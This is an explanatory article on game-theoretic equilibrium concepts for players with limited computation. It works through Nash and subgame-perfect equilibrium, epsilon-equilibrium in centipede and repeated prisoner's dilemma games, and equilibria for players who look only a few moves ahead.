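# Equilibrium concepts for players with limited computation

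## What makes a strategy profile stable, and where can limited computation enter?

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Economists and computer scientists use equilibria to predict behaviour when each party's result depends on what the others do, as with prices in a market with two sellers, bids in an auction or moves in a board game. The standard definitions do not limit how much players can compute. Each player may consider every strategy the rules allow, however complicated, and knows exactly what each one would earn.

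No real player can do this in a sizeable game. Since the 1980s, game theorists have developed other definitions of equilibrium for players who see only a few moves ahead, have little memory, lose some of their payoff when they compute more, or have to rely on efficient algorithms. The choice of definition affects which behaviour counts as stable. For example, two players with small memories can cooperate to the end of a game in which players with unlimited powers of calculation may have to betray each other from the first round.

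### Strategies, best responses and Nash equilibrium

In its simplest form, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy profile is a combination of one complete strategy for each player, and a payoff function assigns a number to every profile. Payoffs represent whatever the player cares about, so a higher payoff is always better for that player.

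The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any other, given the other players' strategies. Here defection is always the best response, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

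A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Write uᵢ for the payoff of player i, sᵢ for that player's strategy and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′,

uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Apt and Simon (2022) use this form in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. A switch from sᵢ to sᵢ′ is called a deviation, and the inequality must hold for every deviation. Mutual defection meets this condition, but mutual cooperation does not, because a player who defects alone goes from 3 to 5. Both players still prefer the (3, 3) of mutual cooperation to the (1, 1) of mutual defection.

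Some games have no equilibrium in definite choices. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so whoever is losing always wants to switch. In equilibrium, both players toss their coins. Once players may randomise, u stands for the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

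A Nash equilibrium is stable only in the sense that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The definition doesn't explain how players would reach one. Apt and Simon give a version of the prisoner's dilemma with moves in turn, in which four successive profitable deviations return the players to the profile they started from. They also prove that in any finite game where players move in turn and see all earlier moves, from every profile some sequence of profitable deviations leads to a Nash equilibrium, although players who choose their deviations badly can still cycle.

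A looser definition allows for gains too small to matter. A profile is an epsilon-equilibrium if no deviation gains more than a fixed amount ε:

uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + ε.

An epsilon-equilibrium with ε = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium when ε is at least 2. Since ε is an amount of payoff, whether 2 is small or large depends on the stakes. The definition also doesn't explain why a player would pass up the extra payoff.

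### Empty threats and subgame perfection

When players move in turn, a game tree describes the game. Each node is a point at which one player moves, each branch from it is a possible move, and each end point lists the players' payoffs. A history is the sequence of moves made so far. A strategy must specify a move for every history after which it is the player's turn, including histories that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A subgame is what remains of the game after some history, treated as a separate game.

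A game tree with two moves is enough to show a weakness of Nash equilibrium in such games. In *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, Sakahara and Sato (2025) describe a local shop that decides whether to open a second store in a town where a chain already has a branch. If the shop enters, the chain either accommodates it or fights. They use only the players' rankings of the three results, which the following payoffs fit, with the shop's listed first: (1, 3) if the shop stays out, (2, 2) if it enters and the chain accommodates, and (0, 0) if it enters and the chain fights.

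In one Nash equilibrium, the shop stays out and the chain plans to fight any entry. The shop earns 1 and would earn 0 by entering, so it has no reason to deviate. The chain has no reason to deviate either, because it earns 3 whatever it plans to do after entry, as long as the shop stays out. But if the shop did enter, the chain would earn 0 by fighting and 2 by not fighting, so the equilibrium depends on a threat that the chain would be better off not carrying out.

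Reinhard Selten's remedy, published in 1965, was to apply the test everywhere in the tree. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that play never reaches. Writing "| h" for payoffs counted from history h onwards, the condition is that for every history h, every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′,

uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ | h) ≤ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ | h).

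The threat fails this test at the history "the shop has entered". In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the shop enters and the chain accommodates. Adding ε to the right-hand side gives a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium, which Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) define for repeated games in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*. The threat profile is a Nash equilibrium even with ε = 0, but it is a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium only if ε is at least 2.

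Backward induction is the standard way to find subgame-perfect equilibria. One starts at a node where every move ends the game, picks the best move for the player choosing there, and replaces the node with the resulting payoffs. One then repeats this step on the smaller tree until only the starting point is left. Apt and Simon show that for a finite tree this procedure finds all the subgame-perfect equilibria and nothing else, provided one follows up every option when a player's best moves are tied. If no player is ever indifferent between two end points, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

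The procedure works because of the one-deviation property. To check whether a profile is subgame perfect in a finite game, it is enough to check at each node whether the player moving there would gain by changing only that move. This takes fewer checks than trying every alternative strategy. A player with three yes-or-no decisions has seven alternatives to any given strategy, but only three of them change a single move, and the difference grows very fast with the number of decisions.

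### A six-move centipede

In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding what to do with a pot of money. On each turn, a player can take, which ends the game and gives that player the larger share, or pass, which makes the pot grow and gives the other player the next choice. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981, and Ken Binmore named it after a version with a hundred moves. The six-move version below comes from *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), which reports the first laboratory experiment on the game. The pot starts at 0.50 and doubles with each pass, and the larger share is always four times the smaller.

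| Move | Who chooses | Player 1's payoff if the mover takes | Player 2's payoff if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 3.20 | 12.80 |

If both players pass every time, player 1 receives 25.60 and player 2 receives 6.40.

Backward induction starts at move 6, where player 2 takes because taking yields 12.80 and passing yields 6.40. At move 5, player 1 can take 6.40 or pass and get 3.20 when player 2 takes, so player 1 takes. Because the other player would take next, passing also halves the mover's payoff at every earlier move, from 3.20 to 1.60 at move 4, 1.60 to 0.80 at move 3, 0.80 to 0.40 at move 2, and 0.40 to 0.20 at move 1. In the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players therefore take at every opportunity.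 The game ends at move 1, with 0.40 for player 1 and 0.10 for player 2. Each would have received 64 times as much if both had passed throughout.

Even without subgame perfection, no Nash equilibrium in definite choices lasts beyond the first move. If play ended with a take at any later move, the other player could have doubled their own payoff by taking one move earlier, and if nobody ever took, player 2 could have doubled theirs by taking at the last move. Each player has three decisions and therefore eight strategies, but as Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, only four of the eight lead to different play: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. Of the 64 pairs of full strategies, 16 are Nash equilibria. In all 16, player 1 takes at move 1 and player 2 would take at move 2, and they differ only in the plans for moves 3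 to 6.

This reasoning demands a lot of the players. Player 1 takes 0.40 at the start because of what player 2 would do five moves later, and because of what each would expect the other to expect at every move in between. Robert Aumann proved that play follows the backward-induction path in games without ties if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. A player who can follow only two or three steps of this reasoning has no such reason to take at move 1. McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects took at move 1 in only 1% of the six-move games, according to EconPort, an online economics library.

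### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

The second game repeats the prisoner's dilemma ten times with the payoffs given above. Both players know that there are ten rounds, see each other's past choices, and add up their payoffs. They choose simultaneously within each round, so backward induction proceeds round by round. In round 10, there are no later rounds to influence and defection earns more whatever the other player does, so both defect after every possible history. In round 9, the players know that both will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so they treat round 9 as a single prisoner's dilemma and defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Both players therefore defect ten times and earn 10 each, whereas cooperating in all ten rounds would have earned them 30 each. Sakahara and Sato remark that the result is the same for any finite number of repetitions.

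The weaker definition does not allow cooperation here either. If a Nash equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect from then on, gaining at least 1 immediately. Constant defection earns at least 1 per round against any opponent, and the player was getting exactly 1 in each later round, so the player would lose nothing afterward. The deviation would therefore raise the player's payoff, so the profile could not have been an equilibrium.

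The number of strategies in this game also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Each round has four possible results, so there are 4 histories after one round, 16 after two, and 349,525 in all at which a player might have to choose between cooperating and defecting. A strategy specifies a choice at each of these histories, so each player has 2 to the power 349,525 strategies, a number with more than 105,000 digits. Taken literally, the definition of Nash equilibrium requires that none of these strategies would give a player a higher payoff than the one they are using, given the other player's strategy.

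Most of those strategies are of no interest, and one very simple strategy does a lot of work in the theory. Grim trigger means: cooperate until the other player defects, and from then on always defect. Against a player who uses it, cooperating throughout earns 30. A player who first defects in round k earns 3 in each of the k − 1 rounds before, 5 in round k, and at best 1 in each of the 10 − k rounds after, because grim trigger never forgives and cooperating against a defector earns 0. The total is

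3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) = 12 + 2k.

If both players use grim triggers, each gets 30. A player who deviates by defecting in round 1 gets 14, in round 8 gets 28, and in round 9 gets 30, the same as cooperating. Only defecting in round 10 gives more, 32, and this gain of 2 is the only reason the pair of grim triggers is not a Nash equilibrium.

The centipede game is similar. If both players always pass, player 1 gets 25.60, which is more than he could get by taking at any move, so he cannot gain by deviating. Player 2 can gain only by taking at move 6. In both games, one profitable deviation at the very end keeps the cooperative profile from being an equilibrium, and backward induction then rules out cooperation from the start.

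### A solution that nobody can compute

Both games are small enough to solve on paper. Like them, chess has a finite tree, players who move in turn and no hidden information. A theorem shows that either White has a strategy that wins against every defence, or Black has one, or each side has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw.

The proof starts with games that cannot end in a draw. If the player to move has a move that leads to a position they can win, they can win from the current position. If every move leads to a position the opponent can win, the opponent can win. Applying this reasoning backward from the end of the game tree shows that one player must have a winning strategy at the start. In chess, if every draw counts as a win for Black, the same argument shows that either White can force a real win or Black can force at least a draw. If every draw counts as a win for White instead,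 either Black can force a real win or White can force at least a draw. Together, these results leave only three cases: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

Textbooks usually credit the theorem to a 1913 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Apt and Simon report that two historians of the subject found only the idea in that paper and traced the first rigorous statement and proof to László Kalmár in the late 1920s.

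A century later nobody knows which of the three cases is true. Backward induction, the method in the proof, would give the answer, but the tree is far too large for any computer to work through. A game starts with thirty-two pieces, and programs working backwards from the checkmates have tabulated perfect play only for all positions with up to seven. A newer, partial table for eight pieces covers slightly more than half of the eight-piece endings that players reach on Lichess, a chess website.

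Nash equilibrium is an awkward definition of stability for players with limited computation, because it counts improvements that no one can find as much as obvious ones. When two grandmasters play chess, one of them could almost certainly do better against the other's strategy, so their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. Yet neither player, nor anyone advising them, may be able to find the better strategy.

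### Where a bound can enter

The pair of grim triggers is unstable because a player can gain 2 by one deviation, cooperating until round 10 and then defecting. The pair would be stable if no strategy that does this were available to the player, if using one carried a penalty of more than 2, or if the player could not tell that it was profitable. A limit on computation can enter the definition of equilibrium in these three places: which deviations are available, what penalty they carry, and how accurately a player can evaluate them.

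Limiting a player's available deviations reduces the set of strategies sᵢ′ for which the inequality must hold, without changing the payoffs. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives the example of a three-move centipede game. Taking yields (2, 0) at the first move, (1, 3) at the second and (4, 2) at the third, and passing throughout yields (3, 5). Player 1 chooses at the first and third moves but must pass with the same probability, p, at both. If player 2 always passes, an unrestricted player 1 would pass first and then take, for a payoff of 4. The restricted player 1 can't do this, because any chance of taking at the third move means an equal chance of taking at the first, which yields only 2. Player 1's expected payoff is 2 + 2p − p², which increases up to p = 1. Player 2 gets 5 by passing and 3 by taking. Always passing is therefore an equilibrium, even though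 player 1 would get more by taking at the last move if that choice could be made separately.

Taking at once is still an equilibrium of that game, provided player 2 passes with a probability of at most one third. In general, shortening the list of deviations only removes inequalities, so a Nash equilibrium remains one as long as its own strategies are still on the list. Such a limit can make new profiles stable, and it can eliminate an old equilibrium by removing a strategy that the equilibrium needs.

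The list can be short because the player is a small machine with few internal states, or because the player has to choose strategies that an efficient algorithm can carry out. In computer science, the standard definition of an efficient algorithm is one that a Turing machine can run in polynomial time. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite set of rules that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, and it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, more than any computer could carry out. Halpern and colleagues model players as Turing machines that run in polynomial time and may toss coins, and count only those deviations that such machines can compute.

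Definitions of this kind usually need a term for gains that are too small to count. A quantity that depends on the problem size k is negligible if, for every fixed power c, it is smaller than 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. For example, the chance of guessing a secret key of k random bits is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is negligible, but a chance of 1 in k² is not. This definition suits players limited to polynomial time, because a player who makes polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance of succeeding at all.

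Polynomial time and negligible gains describe what happens as problems grow, so they place no limit on players in a single game of fixed size. A machine for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma could store the right choice for each of the 349,525 histories in a table and look it up quickly. The polynomial bound starts to matter in a family of games with increasing numbers of rounds or increasingly large keys, where the tables outgrow any polynomial.

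When computation has a cost, every strategy stays available, but the player's payoff is now uᵢ minus the cost of the computation that the strategy requires. A player who waits until round 10 to defect has to count the rounds. If counting costs more than 2 and grim trigger costs nothing, the deviation is no longer profitable. Costs can also break an equilibrium, because a player whose equilibrium strategy is costly may prefer one that costs less and earns nearly as much.

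A player who makes errors of evaluation compares estimated payoffs instead of the true payoffs used in the original definition. In the centipede game, a player at the first move who can see only two moves ahead needs a rule for scoring the unfinished position, and whether passing looks better depends on that rule. A player who judges each strategy by trying it a few times gets estimates that depend on luck. Either player may miss a real gain or pursue one that doesn't exist, so errors of evaluation alone can make a profile stable or unstable.

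Limited computation can enter epsilon-equilibrium at more than one of these places. A player may forgo a gain of less than ε because finding the better strategy would take more effort than the gain is worth, or because the player can't detect so small a difference. The inequality is the same in both cases. Roy Radner used this definition in 1980 to show how cooperation can last through most of a long but finite game.

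## What kind of limitation does epsilon-equilibrium describe?

Radner's 1980 paper, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied cartels in Augustin Cournot's model of an industry, where each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. Firms that all hold back output earn more than firms that compete, but each could gain by producing more while the others hold back. If everyone knows when the industry will end, backward induction rules out the cartel, as it rules out cooperation in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The paper assumed instead that firms are satisfied with profits close to those from their best responses. If the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms, the cartel can then last for any given time in equilibrium. If there are many firms compared with the industry's life,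 all equilibria are close to the competitive one.

### Cooperation in a long but finite game

Radner measured payoffs as averages per period, and the result depends on this. In the ten-round dilemma, defecting in the last round against a grim trigger gains 2 in total, or 0.2 per round. Over forty rounds, the best deviation still gains 2 in total, or 0.05 per round. In a game of T rounds it gains 2/T per round, so for any positive ε, a pair of grim triggers is an epsilon-equilibrium once T is at least 2/ε.

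The same ε also allows shorter periods of cooperation. Suppose both players cooperate through round k and defect afterwards, and any earlier defection sets off permanent defection. The best deviation is to defect in round k, which again gains 2, whatever k is. With ε = 0.2, the ten-round game therefore has epsilon-equilibria with every number of cooperative rounds from zero to ten.

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), drawing on a later paper by Radner, offers one explanation of why players might end up at the cooperative end of this range. Suppose a player uses a grim trigger against an opponent who stops cooperating after round k. The player forgoes a gain of 2 by not defecting in round k, then loses 1 by cooperating in the next round, when the opponent first defects. The total loss is never more than 3, which is 0.3 per round over ten rounds and 0.075 over forty. A player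 who stops cooperating too early can lose far more. Over ten rounds against a grim trigger, defecting from the start earns 14 when 32 was possible, a loss of 1.8 per round. In a long game, then, conditional cooperation to the end is close to a best response to any stopping time the other player might choose.

Friedman and Oprea tested this idea on students who played one-minute prisoner's dilemmas. In one version, the payoffs were 10 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 18 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The experimenters split the minute into 2 to 60 rounds, or let players switch at any time. They predicted a median cooperation rate of 47% with eight rounds and 96% with free switching, and observed 50% and 89%. With two or four rounds, cooperation never became common. The prediction was less accurate in a version that paid 14 for defecting alone, where the predicted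 rate for eight rounds was 59% and the observed rate was 75%.

These results support the idea that players cooperate for longer when they lose less by waiting. They are weaker evidence for epsilon-equilibrium itself, because the predictions required further assumptions. Friedman and Oprea considered only strategies that cooperate conditionally until some cutoff time, excluded cutoffs that would do worse than waiting until the end, and treated the rest as equally likely. They point out that the game has many other epsilon-equilibria.

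Radner's argument also depends on the final gain staying the same size as the game gets longer, but in the centipede game that gain grows. If both players plan to pass at move 1 and take from move 2 onwards, player 1 forgoes 0.20, so ε must be at least 0.20. Each further pass doubles the required ε, which reaches 6.40 if the players pass throughout. Adding two more moves would raise it to 25.60. The forgone gain per move would also rise, from about 1.07 to 3.20, so cooperation is harder to justify in a longer centipede game.

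### The gain when the last round arrives

In the last round of a forty-round prisoner's dilemma, the player chooses between cooperating for a payoff of 3 and defecting for 5. Defecting in the last round gains 2 however many rounds the game has. Averaged over forty rounds, that is 0.05 per round. A player who considered this too small to matter at the start may feel differently about gaining 2 from a single decision.

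The plain definition of epsilon-equilibrium compares whole strategies from the first move, with no separate test at that moment. It therefore also allows mistakes in parts of the game that play doesn't reach, such as the chain's threat to fight the shop. In one of the centipede game's 16 exact Nash equilibria, the players plan to take at moves 1 to 5 and player 2 plans to pass at move 6. But in the subgame that starts at move 5, player 1 takes 6.40 when passing would bring 25.60. The profile is an epsilon-equilibrium in every subgame only if ε is at least 19.20.

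Testing every subgame leaves open when to value the gain. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, separate two answers. In Radner's version, which they call ex ante perfect, players value a gain from the standpoint of the start of the game. Let w(h) be the value at the start of one unit of payoff received at history h. The condition, for every history, player and deviation, is

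w(h) × [uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ | h) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ | h)] ≤ ε.

If players average over T rounds, w(h) is 1/T. If they discount the future, it shrinks with every round that passes before h. In a contemporaneous perfect epsilon-equilibrium, players value the gain at the point where they would deviate, so w(h) drops out:

uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ | h) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ | h) ≤ ε.

Since w(h) is at most 1, every profile that passes the contemporaneous test also passes the ex ante test. When players simply add up their payoffs, the two tests are the same.

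Mailath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their trigger strategy tells a player to defect after either player has defected, including the player herself. Under the ordinary grim trigger, a player who has just defected goes back to cooperating, and the other might do better to forgive. With their version and these payoffs, no deviation at any history gains more than 2. If players value each round at 90% of the one before, a gain of 2 in round 40 is worth only about 0.03 at the start. The trigger strategies are therefore an ex ante perfect epsilon-equilibrium for an ε of 0.04, but a contemporaneous one only if ε is at least 2.

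How far cooperation unravels depends on ε. In the ten-round game with payoffs added up, if ε is below 2, no ε-equilibrium has both players cooperate through some round and defect from then on, because either could gain 2 by defecting in the last cooperative round. If ε is below 1, backward induction still works for players who don't randomise, because defecting in a single round always gains at least 1.

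When ε is between 1 and 2, cooperation is still possible under a more elaborate plan. Suppose both players cooperate for eight rounds, then only player 1 defects in round 9 and only player 2 defects in round 10. If either departs from this plan, both defect from then on. Each player earns 29 under the plan. Player 2 accepts 0 in round 9 because 5 follows in round 10. Player 1's only profitable deviation is to defect in round 10 as well, which gains 1, so the plan passes the contemporaneous test with ε = 1.

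Radner had also considered valuing gains at the time of the decision, but as an average over the remaining rounds. As Mailath and colleagues note, this lets cooperation continue until close to the end. With ε = 0.5, two players can cooperate through round 7 of the ten-round game, because a gain of 2 spread over the four remaining rounds, counting round 7, is exactly 0.5 per round. In round 8 it would be 0.67, which exceeds ε. Cooperation therefore ends before players would have to forgo a gain in the last round, but they must still treat the same gain of 2 as smaller when more rounds remain.

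### Indifference, switching costs and mistaken estimates

*On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) describes ε as a level of deviation from optimising behaviour. This doesn't explain why players fall short of the optimum, and the reason affects which uses of the concept are justified.

Players may not care about small gains. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the example of a small wheat trader who could raise the price a little by withholding wheat but won't take the time to work out how to earn a few extra cents. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg object in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* that a few very price-sensitive players are enough to upset an epsilon-equilibrium, and that in a large population it may be hard to find one ε that suits everybody.

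Switching strategies may also reduce a player's payoff. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that such a penalty can turn any epsilon-equilibrium into an exact one. The paper uses machine games, in which players choose programs and computation can affect payoffs. If each player loses slightly more than ε by switching to a different program, no switch is profitable, because none gained more than ε before the penalty. In the ten-round dilemma, a penalty of 2.01 makes the pair of grim triggers an exact equilibrium. Halpern and Pass find this reading most appealing when players receive a ready-made strategy, such as a cryptographic protocol posted on a web page, and any alternative would take work to implement.

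The charge discourages players from abandoning whichever strategy they start with, whether that is a grim trigger or a plan to cooperate for three rounds. It also doesn't support Radner's use of long games. A player who switches once incurs the charge once and gains 2 in total, however many rounds there are, so a charge of 0.05 won't stop anyone from defecting at the end of a forty-round game. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know which program is best, so they don't charge them for working it out, although they note that the cost of a program could include the cost of searching for it.

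Finally, ε may stand for an error in the payoffs. Mailath and colleagues consider an economist whose model of a game is slightly wrong and who doesn't want to miss any equilibrium of the real game. Every Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are within ε/2 of the model's is an epsilon-equilibrium of the model. If players don't randomise, the converse also holds, because raising each player's payoff from an epsilon-equilibrium by ε/2 and lowering the payoff from every deviation by the same amount makes it a Nash equilibrium. For the pair of grim triggers, this raises the equilibrium payoff from 30 to 31 and lowers the payoff from deviating from 32 to 31. The corresponding result for subgame perfection holds for the contemporaneous version but not for the ex ante one. In a forty-round dilemma, for example, small changes to the payoffs cannot remove a gain of 2 in the last round.

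If the players themselves make the errors, ε describes much less. A player whose estimates can each be wrong by up to ε/2 may choose a strategy that falls short of the best by up to ε, so the resulting profile is an epsilon-equilibrium. But the same errors can lead players to leave an exact equilibrium. In a single-round dilemma, a player who misjudges payoffs by up to 1 might value cooperating against a defector at 1 instead of 0, and defecting at 0 instead of 1, and so abandon mutual defection. Predicting which profiles would last requires knowing how the players form their estimates.

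Behaviour alone may not reveal which reading is right. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Subgame perfection predicts offers close to zero, but in the experiments that *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reviews, many proposers offered half. On average, players earned only $0.99 less per game than their best responses would have earned them. Proposers who offered half may not have cared about a slightly larger share, or they may not have known that the other player would accept less, which they would never find out if they kept offering half. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* also objects that an ε of $0.99 allows too much, since one approximate equilibrium has half of the offers at $5 and another has all of them at $0.05.

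### Obvious gains and hidden gains

None of these readings accounts for how hard a better strategy is to find. Suppose a player gets 1 for doing nothing or 2 for typing the right number. In one version of the game, the right number appears on the screen. In another, the screen shows the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, and the right number is the smaller prime. In both versions, doing nothing forgoes a gain of 1, so it counts as an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 1. The threshold is the same even though any player could easily get the higher payoff in the first version and perhaps nobody could in the second.

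An ε large enough to cover gains that players can't find may be so large that every combination of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium. If a win in chess is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a strategy that a losing grandmaster can't find might turn the loss into a win, for a gain of 1. But when ε = 1, every pair of chess strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium, including one in which a player resigns on the first move.

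In Radner's case, the gain that players pass up is very easy to find. Anyone who knows which round is the last can see that defecting in it would gain them more. Epsilon-equilibrium therefore explains cooperation by how little players lose from it, and it applies equally to players who can calculate without limit but don't mind the loss.

Because ε limits an expected gain, it also does not distinguish small, regular losses from rare, large ones. Mailath and colleagues give an example in which one of a player's two actions is always worse than the other by 1. A player who chooses the worse action once in a hundred times loses 0.01 on average, which an ε of 0.01 permits, yet no small adjustment to the payoffs would make that action a good choice. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 gives the same average loss, but a player who tries out strategies a few times would probably never see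 that loss happen.

### How far an epsilon-equilibrium can be from an exact one

Despite its name, an epsilon-equilibrium need not be close to an exact equilibrium. The following game, adapted from Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2009), is an example. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1.05, 1 | 500, 500 |

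Down is better than Up for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response to Down is Right. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (Down, Right), which gives each player 500. With ε = 0.1, (Up, Left) is also an epsilon-equilibrium, because player 1 could gain only 0.05 by switching to Down and player 2 would lose 1 by switching to Right. (Up, Left) gives each player 1, and replacing 500 with a larger number can make the gap between the two payoffs as large as desired.

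The definition covers only one player's deviation at a time, so it leaves out how one player's move affects the other's. If player 1 switched to Down, player 2 could gain 499 by switching to Right. Shoham and Leyton-Brown doubt that players would stay at Up and Left. Player 1 may not care about gaining 0.05, but may expect player 2 to notice that Down is always better for player 1 and to respond with Right, which would make Down worth 500 more than Up.

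This matters to people who compute equilibria because they often settle for approximate ones, which are usually easier to find. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how programs learn from rewards, describes a common measure of progress that adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. At Up and Left the total is 0.05, which looks like near-success. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) also points out that finding an epsilon-equilibrium doesn't necessarily help in finding an exact one, because there may be no exact equilibrium nearby.

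An epsilon-equilibrium can also be much better for the players than any exact equilibrium. In the forty-round dilemma, each player earns 120 when both use grim triggers, but only 40 in any exact equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues warn that an approximate equilibrium can therefore set an unrealistic benchmark for what self-interested players will achieve. Making ε smaller closes the gap if the length of the game stays fixed. In the ten-round game, players who don't randomise must defect throughout once ε falls below 0.1 per round. In Radner's result, the gap remains because the game gets longer as ε shrinks, so the players continue to average 3 per round instead of 1.

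In some games, approximate equilibria stay close to exact ones. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) studies two-player games in which small changes to the payoffs don't move the equilibria far, and shows that the approximate equilibria it computes are close to exact ones. The game in the table lacks this property, because lowering player 1's payoff from 1.05 to 1 makes Up and Left an exact equilibrium.

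## What is stable when players look only a few moves ahead?

Epsilon-equilibrium lets players pass up only small gains, and it still compares complete strategies for the whole game. Chess players can't compare complete strategies. They look a few moves ahead, judge the positions they could reach, choose a move, and look again after the opponent's reply. A player's lookahead depth is the number of moves or rounds the player can examine before choosing. The evaluation function is the rule that scores unfinished positions where the lookahead stops.

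Game theorists have two main definitions of equilibrium for players who look only a few moves ahead, which differ in how players predict the moves within view. Under the first, the player about to move solves the visible part of the game as if it were the whole game. Under the second, players know from experience how play will continue over the next few moves.

### Solving the visible part of the tree

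*Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) illustrates the first approach with a chess endgame. Black has a king and a pawn that needs two more steps to become a queen, and White has a king and two far-advanced pawns. Black looks two moves ahead and counts material, so Black pushes the pawn. White's king then steps forward, which leaves Black no legal move except to make the queen, and White gives checkmate with a pawn. Black missed the checkmate because it was more than two moves ahead and the material count did not reflect the threat.

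In one model, a sight function specifies which finite part of the remaining tree a player can see at each history. The player treats that part as a game of its own and ranks the positions at its edge using an ordered list of properties, such as "opponent checkmated", "draw" and "material advantage". To compare two positions, the player goes down the list to the first property that only one of them has, and prefers the position that has it.

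A profile s is a sight-compatible equilibrium if, at every history h where some player i must move, the game visible from h has a subgame-perfect equilibrium v with

sᵢ(h) = vᵢ(h).

Each move is the first move of some solution to the part of the game the mover can see. Players need not follow the rest of that solution, because the next player looks from a new position and solves a different game. The mover knows how the opponent ranks positions and assumes that the opponent sees everything the mover sees.

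Such an equilibrium always exists when players move in turn. Each visible game is finite, even if the full game never ends, so backward induction solves it. Solving the visible game at every history and keeping only the first move of each solution produces a complete profile that satisfies the definition.

If players can see to the end of the game from every position, each visible game is a whole subgame, so the sight-compatible equilibrium is the subgame-perfect one, provided there are no ties. With shorter sight, the two can differ. *Preference at First Sight* (Liu, 2016) gives the conditions under which they agree for a single decision-maker.

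### The centipede with two moves in view

Suppose both players in the six-move centipede can see two moves, their own and the next player's. They also need an evaluation function for the positions where their sight ends. In *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2018), players explore the continuations from such a position at random and average the final payoffs they find. The centipede is small enough to average over every ending instead.

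At move 1, the furthest position player 1 can see is move 3, which the players reach if both pass. The game can end in five ways from there. Player 1's payoffs in these endings are 1.60, 0.80, 6.40, 3.20 and 25.60, an average of 7.52, and player 2's average is 4.88. At move 2, taking is worth 0.80 to player 2 and passing appears to be worth 4.88, so player 1 expects player 2 to pass. Player 1 then compares 0.40 for taking now with 7.52 for passing, and passes.

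The table repeats this calculation at each move. Each cell gives the payoff from taking, followed by the apparent payoff from passing.

| Move | Who chooses | What the next player would compare | What the mover compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 0.80 or 4.88 | 0.40 or 7.52 | Pass |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1.60 or 9.00 | 0.80 or 6.00 | Pass |
| 3 | Player 1 | 3.20 or 6.93 | 1.60 or 11.73 | Pass |
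| 4 | Player 2 | 6.40 or 14.40 | 3.20 or 9.60 | Pass |
| 5 | Player 1 | 12.80 or 6.40 | 6.40 or 3.20 | Take |

At move 5, player 1 can first look ahead to the end of the game, sees that player 2 would take at move 6, and so takes immediately. Player 1 gets 6.40 and player 2 gets 1.60, each 16 times as much as in the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

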